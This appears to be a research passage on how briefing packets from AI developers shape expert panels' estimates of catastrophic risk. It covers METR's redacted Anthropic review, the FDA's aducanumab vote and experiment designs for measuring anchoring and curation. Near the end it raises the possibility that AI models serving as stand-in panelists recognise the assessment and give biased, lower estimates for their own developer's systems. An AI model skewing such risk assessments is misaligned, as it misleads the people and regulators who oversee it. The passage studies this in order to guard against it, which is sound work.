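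METR's "twice" and Anthropic's threshold measure slightly different things. AI was presumably already helping with research during METR's baseline period, so METR's figure may understate how much research has sped up since before AI assistance. But the figure also includes acceleration from other causes, so it overstates AI's contribution.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR's team heard this figure at the company but treated it as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training runs, so the figure is a poor measure of how quickly the company's models improve.

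METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions. Anthropic told METR that it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

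Anthropic had removed little or nothing from METR's earlier reviews.

| Review | METR's main sources | What Anthropic removed from the review |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal material, answers to questions | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Full report, internal review, answers to questions | A few details, through one reworded issue |
| May 2026 | Survey questions, internal monitoring results, summaries | Nothing |
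| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Nothing |
| 5 November 2026 | 11 weeks of data and interviews | Most of the most informative evidence |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the review of 20 October. The three METR researchers who wrote it call it relatively lightweight. After feedback from Anthropic, they changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Of the five reviews, theirs was the least thorough and had nothing redacted, while the most thorough had the most redacted. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that reviewers who see more confidential material have more to leave out, so a review may be unredacted because the reviewer saw little that was sensitive.

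A review of redactions also covers only what the developer wrote in the report. In March, METR examined the five passages Anthropic cut from its public sabotage report and thought publishing them wouldn't have improved the public's understanding much. But METR didn't assess whether the report should have included information that Anthropic had shared only in private messages, and some of that information had changed METR's mind.

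Details of how AI speeds up research would help competitors whatever the data showed, so the November redactions don't imply that Anthropic was hiding bad news. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's own August statement, so it wasn't suppressing an alarming overall answer. But the redactions prevent readers from judging how strong the evidence is. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and another team might have read it as pointing to 1.3 or to 3.

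A panel briefed with the public assessment would know what METR concluded but few of the reasons. It would have to trust METR's judgement much as it would otherwise have to trust the developer's. That is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a low estimate of the risk.

### The committee that asked for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report and asked for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard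 for others to verify. She called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted a case for withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

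Byrne's distinction is sound but incomplete. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so the risk to Anthropic is that the material leaks or the committee publishes it. That risk is real, and Anthropic had already taken a similar one with METR under a nondisclosure agreement. The exchange also shows that an outside review may not give other people access to the evidence behind it. METR could tell the committee its conclusions but had no right to hand over the evidence, and Anthropic, which had that right, declined to do so.

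### A drug panel that rejected a favourable packet

A case from US drug regulation is closer to a forecasting panel, because outside experts read a packet, discussed it and gave individual answers. In November 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked an advisory committee about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease made by the company Biogen. Biogen had stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that both would fail. When more data were included, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

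The FDA and a drug's maker usually write separate briefing documents for such a meeting. This time they wrote one together, and the agency's clinical reviewers took a favourable view of the positive trial. Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, disagreed and concluded in his own review, which was included in the packet, that the evidence didn't establish a benefit and that the second trial contradicted the first.

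The 11 voting members sided with the statistician.

| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, viewed without regard to the negative one, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller early trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| With everything considered, can the positive trial serve as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

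The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, but on different grounds. Aducanumab clears amyloid plaques from the brain, and the agency decided that this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The committee hadn't voted on whether plaque removal could stand in for a benefit. It had formed its own view of the evidence, but the FDA could still choose which question would decide the approval. Three committee members resigned in protest. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with Biogen, including on the briefing document.

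Massie's review is probably one reason the joint document didn't persuade the committee. Unlike the participants in Brenner and colleagues' experiments who read only one side, members had the opposing case in their packet. They could also see the results of both trials, so they knew about the negative one even when they were asked in the first question to disregard it. They had a familiar standard to apply, because the FDA normally expects two convincing trials. Before they opened the packet, they also knew from public reports that Biogen had once given up on the drug.

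Nobody can say which of these mattered most, because no other committee voted on the same packet without the dissent. The evidence may have been so mixed that any competent group would have rejected it. The joint document may still have influenced the vote, since a more critical one might have turned some "uncertain" answers into "no".

A panel on AI risk would have few of these advantages. It would have no agreed standard like two convincing trials, and it might never hear of a failed test unless the developer mentioned it. The nearest equivalent to Massie's review is the Anthropic Alignment Stress-Testing team's internal critique of the company's sabotage reports, which METR received in draft. Unlike Massie, who worked for the regulator, the team's members work for the company whose reports they criticise.

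## Which experiments could measure these effects?

Carlsmith's reviewers, METR and the FDA's committee each read one packet, and nobody gave a comparable group a different one. An experiment could assign different packets at random, so that any difference between the groups' estimates would come from the packets or from chance. Economists have often used this method to study other beliefs, such as expectations about the economy, and *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys how they do it. No known study has applied the method to a developer's risk assessment.

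### Twelve versions of one packet

A factorial experiment varies several things at once and uses every combination. For a packet about one AI model, a researcher could vary:

- the developer's figure, which is absent, low (0.01%) or high (1%)
- the selection, which is either the full file of evidence or the developer's choice from it
- the order, with the safeguard tests either before or after the capability results

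That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and estimates the probability that the same event will happen by the same date. The researcher converts the answers to base-10 log-odds before comparing groups. Every participant's answer is used in every comparison, so one experiment can measure all three effects with the same number of participants as a study of one effect.

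| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| High figure against low figure | The pull of the number, including any justified part |
| Either figure against no figure | The effect of putting a figure in the packet at all |
| Developer's choice against full file | The effect of curation |
| Safeguards last against capabilities last | The effect of order |
| High–low gap with the full file against the same gap with the developer's choice | Whether seeing more evidence weakens the pull of the figure |

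*Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) calls comparing a high figure with a low one an "active control" design, and comparing a figure with no figure a "passive control" design. Adding any figure tells members what the developer thinks, but it also shows them what sort of number people give for this risk. Comparing high with low cancels out the effects that the two figures have in common. An organiser deciding whether to include the figure needs the passive comparison, but its result depends on what members would have estimated without the figure. If people who see no figure average 0.01%, adding a figure of 0.01% will appear to do nothing, even if it would have lowered the estimates of a panel that started at 1%.

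The full file of test results is the hardest part to obtain because only the developer of a commercial model has it. A researcher could take an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run all the tests independently. A colleague could then play the developer and receive a bonus if the panel's estimate is low.

The researcher also has to decide beforehand how to treat answers of 0%, since zero has no log-odds. If 9 people in a group of 174 answer zero, counting them as one in a billion instead of one in a million would lower the group's mean log-odds (base 10) by about 0.16, which is half the size of a twofold shift. Comparing medians avoids this problem, but it takes about 1.6 times as many people to get the same precision if the answers follow a bell curve on the log scale.

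### How many people it would take

For a comparison of two equal groups, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimates and the shift is the difference the researcher wants to detect, both in log10 units. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists (80% power). If the SD is 1, about two thirds of the estimates lie within a factor of ten of the typical one. At that SD, detecting a twofold shift, which is 0.301 in log10 units, requires 15.7/0.0906, or 174 people per group.

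| Shift in the estimate | People per group | People per group if each gives a first estimate | Discussion panels of ten per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 377 | 136 | 72 |
| Twofold | 174 | 63 | 33 |
| Threefold | 69 | 25 | 14 |
| Tenfold | 16 | 6 | 3 |

The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low, because the formula treats the SD as known. An SD of 1 may also be too low, since the final estimates of the 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spanned more than four log10 units. With an SD of 1.5, every number in the table would be 2.25 times as large.

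The effect of the developer's figure should need the fewest participants to measure. If the anchoring index is 0.3 to 0.5, showing one group a figure of 0.01% and the other 1% would put their estimates four to ten times apart, a difference that could be detected with 16 to 44 people per group. In the legal studies, the order in which material was presented shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.2, and detecting an effect of that size would take 134 to 377 people per group.

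A reasonable compromise is 44 people for each of the 12 versions, or 528 in all. This gives 176 people for each setting of the figure, enough to detect a twofold shift in estimates. Selection and order each split the sample in half, so the experiment could detect a 1.75-fold shift from either. It could reliably detect whether the full file reduces the figure's effect only if the high–low gap were about four times as large with the developer's selection as with the full file, for example eightfold compared with twofold.

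Finding 528 experts may be impossible. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the panel in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed. At that rate, a researcher would have to invite about 2,500 experts to recruit 528.

Asking participants for a first estimate reduces the number of people the experiment needs. Everyone reads the parts that all versions share, such as the question, the threat model and the base rates, and gives a probability. They then read the parts that differ and give another. Much of the variation between people already appears in their first estimates, so the researcher can adjust for it. If the first and last estimates have a correlation of 0.8, only 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the variance remains. Each group then needs 63 people instead of 174, and the whole experiment needs about 192, not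 many more than the 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. With a correlation of 0.5, the number needed would fall by only a quarter. The more new evidence people read between the two estimates, the lower the correlation will probably be.

An experiment needs more people if panel members discuss their estimates. Their estimates are then no longer independent, so the researcher assigns and compares whole panels. The increase depends on the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in estimates that lies between panels rather than within them. With panels of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many people. Detecting a twofold shift then takes 33 panels per group without first estimates, or about 12 with them. Even 0.1 may be too low, because discussion is partly meant to bring members' estimates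 closer together. At 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, and a panel of ten gives less information than two independent people.

In the IDEA protocol, members give private estimates before they talk, so a researcher can analyse these person by person to measure the effect of the briefing packet. The researcher can then use the later estimates to see whether discussion enlarges or shrinks that effect. Measuring the influence of discussion still requires many panels, but a smaller study could measure the packet's effect on the private estimates.

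### The cost of asking twice

A first estimate can act as an anchor. A panelist who has written down 1% may stay near it to appear consistent, and the developer's figure will then seem to have less influence than it would on a panel that saw it before making any estimate. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston looked for this kind of distortion across six studies and found little or none.

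A much larger test did find smaller effects when people answered the key question twice. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six political experiments on three samples of Americans, 13,163 people in all, and randomly decided who would answer twice. The effects were smaller with the extra measurement in 16 of the 18 comparisons. They were smaller in all nine comparisons from experiments that, like the packet experiment, gave different people different information, typically by about a quarter. The questions were about opinions on topics such as foreign aid, so the reduction for probabilities could be larger or smaller.

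If asking for a first estimate shrinks a twofold shift by a quarter on the log scale, detecting the remaining shift still takes only 111 people per group, compared with 174 when nobody gives a first estimate. With a correlation of 0.8 between the first and second estimates, asking twice reduces the sample needed unless it removes more than 40% of the effect. But the researcher would report too small an effect, which is a problem when the aim is to measure how strongly a figure influences estimates.

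The Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, checks for this distortion.

| | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Group A | Group B |
| No first estimate | Group C | Group D |

If making a first estimate doesn't bias people's later ones, the gap between A and B should match the gap between C and D. A smaller gap between A and B would mean that people had stuck to their own first numbers.

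A Solomon check, which tests whether making a first estimate changes how people respond to the figures, needs far more people than the main experiment. Suppose one figure leads to estimates four times as high as the other, and making a first estimate reduces this difference by a quarter. Detecting the reduction would take about 940 people per group. A check on a few dozen experts could detect only a very large distortion, so it would be better to run it on a few thousand members of the public and assume that experts respond in roughly the same way.

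A small check that finds no problem is weak evidence that none exists. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain why in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, for a related design where each person goes through both conditions. That design needs even fewer participants. In one survey of 453 people about welfare spending, using both of each person's answers instead of only the first cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. But the first condition can affect the second answer. If it does so more strongly in one sequence than in the other, the estimated effect is wrong by half the difference. Liu and Zhang added such a distortion to the survey data by hand, and the usual test failed to detect it. They advise researchers to argue on substantive grounds that the distortion is small, then report how large it would have to be to overturn the result.

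No participant should judge the same model twice, because most people would remember a figure of 1% when the same packet came back with 0.01%. A participant could instead judge two different models, one with a low figure and one with a high figure. The participants' first answers form a valid experiment by themselves, so the researcher should decide before seeing any data whether the main result will use only those or both sets of answers.

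### Separating bias from learning

A large gap between the low-figure and high-figure groups would show that the figure affects estimates, but not that any panelist made a mistake. Panelists who see a low figure are justified in lowering their estimates somewhat if the developer would be more likely to state such a figure when the risk is low. Nobody knows the true risk, so the researcher can't check which group came closer to it.

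One solution is to use a number that can't contain information, such as a probability participants produce by rolling dice. They could say whether the risk is higher or lower than that number, then give their own estimate. Any gap between the estimates that follow high and low rolls is bias. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) applies the same idea to evidence. Its participants revised their beliefs over ten rounds, and some of the signals were equally likely whichever answer was true. In one version, participants tried to identify a thief, and the uninformative signals were clues that mentioned neither suspect. Participants knew how the signals worked, so they should not have changed their beliefs in response to these. A risk packet could similarly include the result of a safeguard test that safe and hazardous models pass equally often, with a note saying so.

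If a number chosen by rolling dice shifted the panel's estimates, that would be clear evidence of bias. Even if it had no effect, the developer's figure could still bias the panel, because random numbers generally influence estimates less than numbers that seem informative.

A researcher could show each group of panel members the same figure but attribute it to a different source. One group gets 0.01% from a dice roll, another from the developer, and another from a reviewer who saw the same file but has no stake in the answer. Comparing the dice and developer groups' estimates would show how much of the figure's influence comes from trust in the source, and comparing the developer and reviewer groups' estimates would show how much members discount for the developer's interest. If the developer and reviewer groups barely differ, the panel is ignoring the conflict of interest, which would be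 hard to defend. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) suggests another useful comparison, an anchor with no source, where participants consider a number that nobody claims is true.

Panel members may discount a developer's figure but still by too little. To test this, the researcher could ask members beforehand how likely the developer would be to state 0.01% if a catastrophe were coming, and how likely if none were. Bayes' theorem then gives the change that each member's own beliefs justify. Suppose a member estimates the risk at 1% and says the developer would certainly state 0.01% if no catastrophe were coming, and would have a 50% chance of stating it if one were. That member should lower their estimate to 0.5%. If they lower it to 0.18%, they have moved 0.44 log10 units too far by their own account. This tests only whether members are consistent with their own beliefs, since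 their view of the developer could be wrong.

An anchor may change the percentages participants give without changing how large they think the risk is. To check for this, the researcher could also have participants rank the risk against several others, or ask for the percentage again a few weeks later without showing the figure. The effect of a number presented without supporting evidence tends to fade quickly, so a lasting shift is more likely to reflect what participants learned from the briefing packet.

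Only questions with known answers can show whether the panel's trust was justified. A researcher could rebuild packets as they would have looked on a past date, include the interested party's forecast in half of them, and score the panel's estimates against what happened. Suitable questions might include whether outsiders bypassed a model's safeguards within three months of its release, or how the model scored on a later test. AI developers publish few numerical forecasts, so some packets might have to come from fields where interested parties often publish them, such as construction costs or company earnings.

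With enough questions, the researcher can calculate the weight of advice that would have produced the most accurate estimates and compare it with the weight that panels gave. If the best weight was 0.2 and the panels moved 0.4 of the way toward the forecasts, half of their movement was unjustified. If the best weight was 0.6, they trusted the forecasts too little.

People may remember what happened, which can spoil this test. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research showing that people who know an outcome overstate how likely it had looked beforehand. Using obscure cases with the names removed would help, as would asking people at the end whether they recognised any of them. Jackson and colleagues add that sources often disagree widely about how much damage a past incident did, so the correct answer may also be in dispute.

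The largest difficulty is that catastrophes are rare. If 100 past questions each concern an event that had a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none happened, and in that case the panel that gave the lowest estimates would score best. The researcher would have to use more common events and assume that people treat a forecast of 20% much like one of 0.01%. That assumption is doubtful, because people have far more practice with chances like 20%.

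### Two teams with opposite goals

Comparing estimates from panel members who read the developer's selection with estimates from those who read the full file measures the effect of one developer's curation. To find out how far curation could shift estimates, a researcher could give the full file to two teams and ask one to lower the panel's estimate and the other to raise it. Both teams would have the same page limit, use only true statements, and be paid more the further they moved the estimate in their assigned direction. A referee would remove false statements but leave misleading omissions uncorrected. The researcher would then randomly assign each panel member to read one of the two teams' packets or the full file.

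The experiment measures the gap between the two groups' estimates. If the packets lead to estimates of 0.05% and 0.8%, the estimates differ by a factor of 16, or 1.2 log10 units, even though neither packet contains a false statement. Comparing both estimates with the full-file group's shows whether it was easier to push the estimate down or up. The researcher could also test a packet that a real developer had prepared from the same file. If that packet led to an estimate of 0.1%, it would be a quarter of the way from the lowering team's result to the raising team's on the log scale. That would be suspicious if the full file led to 0.4%, but not if it also led to 0.1%.

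Each side needs more than one team, because otherwise a gap could just mean that one team wrote better. Suppose that, among teams with the same goal, the packets' effects on estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one team per side, the standard error of the gap would stay above 0.42 however many people read the packets. With eight teams per side and 12 readers per packet, it would be about 0.21, and the experiment could detect a roughly fourfold gap. That takes 16 teams and 192 readers, the same number of readers as the smaller factorial design.

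Half of the readers should be told what their packet's authors were trying to do. Readers who know this, and know how large the full file was, have grounds to correct for the selection. Any gap that remains among them would show how much curation affects people who know about it. The urn experiments suggest that much of the gap would remain. But those experiments involve only two relevant kinds of evidence, while a reader of a risk file has to guess what kinds might be missing.

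The experiment could overstate the danger from developers, since most have staff who would object to a packet built only to mislead, and outside reviewers who might notice. It could also understate the danger, because a hired team might spend a week on an unfamiliar file, while a developer knows its evidence thoroughly and can decide which tests to run. The gap will also depend on the file. If almost all the evidence points one way, neither team will have much room to slant its packet, so the researcher would need files on several models.

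### Running the experiments honestly

Inventing a low and a high figure and attributing both to the developer would be simplest, but it would deceive participants about a real company and a real danger. Experts who found out might not take part again. They might also suspect the deception during the experiment, which would weaken the figures' effect on their estimates.

Researchers could test the effect of omitted detail by using pairs of true statements from real documents. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up of the company's research less fully than the private version did. A researcher could show each wording to half of the participants. Both wordings describe the same fact at the same point in time, so a difference between the groups would come from what the public wording left out. Researchers could do the same with the survey of Anthropic's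 staff, giving one group only the final count of 0 out of 16 and the other group both that count and the five initial answers that changed.

Other pairs are less suitable. The February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report differ in many passages, so a difference between their readers' estimates would be hard to attribute to any one change. The system card whose summary and body gave different ratings contained a mistake, and showing participants a known mistake without comment is also a form of deception. All of these documents have had press coverage, so specialists may remember them. Participants would have to give the estimate they would have made on the document's date, and those who already knew the other version should be analysed separately.

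Developers describe risk in words rather than probabilities, so researchers would need another source for numerical figures. They could ask several of a developer's staff to each give a probability privately, then show each participant one of these estimates, with a note that other staff gave different answers. If the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1%, researchers could show some participants a real low figure and others a real high one. This would measure the influence of one employee's opinion, which may be weaker than that of an official figure. If a developer published a range, researchers could instead show one group the lower end and another the upper end.

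Researchers could also avoid deceiving participants by asking a hypothetical question, such as what people would say if the developer put the risk at 0.01%. But people may react differently to an imagined figure than to a real one, and the word "if" could remove much of the trust that makes a developer's figure influential.

Researchers should tell participants from the start that they will get one of several packets and that some packets omit information. This warning might make participants more careful than a real panel, so the experiment might understate the effect of curation. Afterwards, participants should receive the full file and a chance to revise their estimates. Estimates made from one-sided packets should never go to a regulator as the panel's view of the risk.

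### AI models as stand-in panelists

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. A panel of AI models could go through all 12 versions of a packet within hours, and a researcher could rerun it after every change. Whether the results tell us anything about human panels depends on how closely the models' answers match people's.

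On some questions, language models' estimates match human experts' estimates well. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which experts estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware with the help of AI, this time with language models playing five security specialists. On average, estimates from a panel run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 percentage points, and estimates from a panel run on Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8. The original study's two human panels differed from each other by more, 16.6 points.

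Murray, Quarks and colleagues compared estimates from their nine human experts with estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the role of five experts. The two agreed less on quantities with no upper limit than on probabilities. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the risk model, so the increases in total risk implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as those implied by Claude's.

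*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared several models with six human security experts on a survey and found little agreement between models and people or among the models. The people also disagreed widely with each other. Agreement was probably better in the malware and ransomware studies partly because humans and models both started from baseline values. Lorenz and Fritz found that human and model estimates were close near a known baseline and diverged as they had to extrapolate. A question about AI catastrophe has no such baseline, so agreement would probably be weaker. However, these studies mostly used models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

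Models' predictions depend on what is in the packet. In another test, Lorenz and Fritz had models predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from the scores of other agents. On one benchmark, the correlation between predictions and results was −0.40 when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and 0.92 when the models had all the information. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names. A researcher could similarly remove one item at a time from a risk packet given to models, and then use the scarce human participants to test the items that most changed the models' estimates.

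The evidence on how stated figures affect models is contradictory. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible to anchors, and another in which stronger GPT models still followed anchors after being told to ignore them. According to work cited in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models resist anchors when they are confident and follow them when they are unsure, whether or not their own answer is correct. Most models are presumably unsure when estimating a tiny probability of catastrophe.

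An experiment's design can also determine its result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured anchoring in nine models in 2,430 ways, varying the instructions, the distance of the anchor, how the anchor appeared, the question and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, compared with a usual human range of 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who tried enough combinations could honestly report that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. Vaccaro recommends registering the models, instructions and analysis before starting and disclosing every earlier trial. Test questions should also be new, since a model's training data may include the classic anchoring experiments. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) used alternative questions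 and anchors for this reason.

A pilot with models would be a particularly misleading guide to sample size, because models' estimates vary less than people's. Suppose the models' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the human experts' had one of 1. A calculation based on the pilot would give 44 people per group to detect a twofold shift, when the experiment needed 174. Giving one model several personas doesn't solve this. In the ransomware study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, different personas on the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart before they were shown each other's answers and 0.5 afterwards. The same persona on different models was still 4.4 points apart at the end. Using several different models is therefore much more important for an AI panel than using several personas.

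Pilots are better suited to finding faults in the packet. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the money lost per attack were oddly low. The briefing gave both the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000), and the models' written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the two, although the question asked only for the amount. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Finding such an ambiguity with a human panel could waste months of experts' time.

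When an experiment tests models on past questions, the researcher has to choose models whose training data ended before the outcome, because telling a model to ignore information about later events doesn't work reliably.

Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that AI models would be judging the risk from systems much like themselves. More capable models may also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment, which could bias their answers in ways that are hard to detect. A researcher could include models from several developers and check whether any gives unusually low estimates for its own developer's systems. This check would miss a bias that all the models share, which only a comparison with human participants could reveal.

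## Which procedures would make the panel less dependent on its packet?

Anchoring on the developer's figure is the easiest fault to address. The organiser leaves the figure out of the packet, collects private estimates, then reveals the figure and collects estimates again. Publishing both sets also solves the double-counting problem, because a regulator can then combine the developer's figure with the estimate the panel made before seeing it.

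### Looking at the trace before the suspect

Forensic scientists have a version of this procedure. Fingerprint and DNA examiners compare a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect, and an examiner who has already seen the suspect's sample may find its features in a smudged trace. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposes a remedy called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the trace and records the result before looking at the suspect's sample. Examiners may revise the first analysis within limits, but they must document any changes.

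Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) recorded such changes in *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*. They had 170 examiners mark the features of a print before and after seeing the print they had to compare it with. Examiners added or deleted features in 90% of the comparisons they declared a match. In the one false match, almost all the supporting features were marked only during the comparison. Many of the other changes were probably sound, because a clear print can help someone read a blurred one, but nobody could have examined the changes without a record of the first markup.

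Background information can affect DNA analysis too. *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used data from a rape case. The original analysts knew that another defendant had implicated the suspect, and they concluded that he could not be excluded. When 17 other examiners saw the same data without the background, one agreed, 12 excluded him and four called the data inconclusive. This was a single case, and the 17 also disagreed with one another, so the background may explain only part of the difference. Studies like this are better evidence that the problem exists than that unmasking makes conclusions more accurate.

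Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the method to other kinds of expert decision in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*. They suggest ordering information by how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is. By those criteria, the developer's argument should come second to last in a packet and its figure last. A panel could give one estimate after reading the base rates and threat model, another after the evidence and the argument, and a final one after the figure. Adding more stages would be risky, because the order experiments suggest that frequent updating can distort an estimate.

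Staged disclosure has panel members write down their own estimate before they see the developer's figure, then make a final one. This mostly avoids wasting the figure, which summarises the judgment of the people who know the model best, but members may stay too close to their first number. People typically move only 0.37 of the way towards advice. If the developer's figure deserved a weight of 0.6, members who moved only that far would make too little use of what the developer knows. A regulator with both estimates and the figure could still apply its own weight.

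A harder problem is that panel members may already know the developer's rating, because Anthropic publishes its ratings and the press reports them. An organiser can ask members what they remember of the rating and report separately the estimates of those who remember nothing. If the model is new or unreleased, the organiser can collect first estimates before the developer publishes its rating.

### Arguing against the number

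Once members have seen the figure, the organiser can ask them to argue against it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this idea, though not on anchors, in *Considering the Opposite*. People with strong views on the death penalty read two studies with conflicting results and tended to become more convinced of what they already thought. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but it did help to ask whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

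In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the technique to anchoring. They took a used car to 60 German mechanics and dealers and suggested it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The two groups' average valuations were about 1,000 marks apart, an anchoring index of nearly 0.5. The gap was much smaller, though still there, among experts who first had to say what counted against the suggested price.

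Asking members why the packet's figure might be wrong takes only a few minutes each, but the organiser should ask for just two or three reasons. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that people who had to list many ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable, apparently because they found the list hard to fill. The question can also bias estimates. If members have to explain only why a low figure might be too low, their estimates may rise even when the figure is accurate. It would be fairer to ask for one reason why it might be too low and one why it might be too high.

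### Who writes the packet

Neither remedy helps with evidence that the developer left out. To address that, the organiser has to take some control over which evidence goes into the packet, starting with who writes it.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) has one group frame the question, another choose the experts and the method, and a third run the elicitation. The experts work from an evidence dossier, which summarizes the relevant data and their limitations. In the Sheffield method, one of three the guidance describes, experts get the dossier in advance and review it with a facilitator before anyone gives an estimate, so they can point out what it lacks.

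A neutral author would probably remove the slant from an AI packet, but could not supply a test result that the developer never handed over. EU food law addresses this problem by requiring companies to disclose studies before they begin. Since March 2021, a company seeking approval for a product such as an additive has had to notify the food safety authority of each study it commissions for the application before the study starts. If the application leaves out one of those studies without a valid reason, the authority can treat the application as invalid. A similar rule for AI developers would make it much harder for them to run ten tests and report only one. The rule would suit planned safety tests better than the quick, informal experiments that developers run all the time.

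American studies of earthquake risk use partisans openly. In the 1980s, two large studies of nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States produced very different average estimates of the hazard. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee investigated, and in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) it blamed much of the disagreement on how the studies had used their experts. Its remedy was to assign roles:

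| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data without arguing for a conclusion |
| Proponent | Argues for one model and defends it against challenges |
| Evaluator | Questions the proponents and weighs all the models, including any the evaluator used to favour |
| Peer reviewer | Watches the process throughout and objects if evaluators neglect a defensible view |

In a review of an AI model, the developer and a critic would be proponents, and the panel members would be evaluators. The critic would write a second packet or a reply to the first. Earlier evidence supports this. People who had read only one side of a legal dispute leaned towards it, and the FDA's committee rejected the favourable case for aducanumab when it also had a statistician's dissent. The critic needs the same access as the developer's authors, because otherwise the critic can only comment on the first packet.

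A critic can also mislead a panel. If the evidence of danger is weak, giving the critic as many pages as the developer will make that evidence look stronger than it is. Evaluators can correct for this only if they have time to question both sides. The seismic procedure is slow, and one study of the central and eastern United States took from 2008 to 2011. AI developers replace their models within months, so a panel would need a much shorter version, perhaps one day in which evaluators question both proponents with a peer reviewer present.

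### The right to ask, and a list of refusals

A panel that can request material depends less on what others choose to show it. METR learned some of its most useful facts about Anthropic's models by asking follow-up questions. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's work at the company from August to October 2026. The organiser should record each refusal and the reason for it, so that the panel can judge whether the developer would also have refused to share a favourable result.

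American courts require a party that withholds a document as privileged to describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim, without revealing its contents. A developer could likewise keep a log with one line for each test, incident or internal review it left out of the packet.

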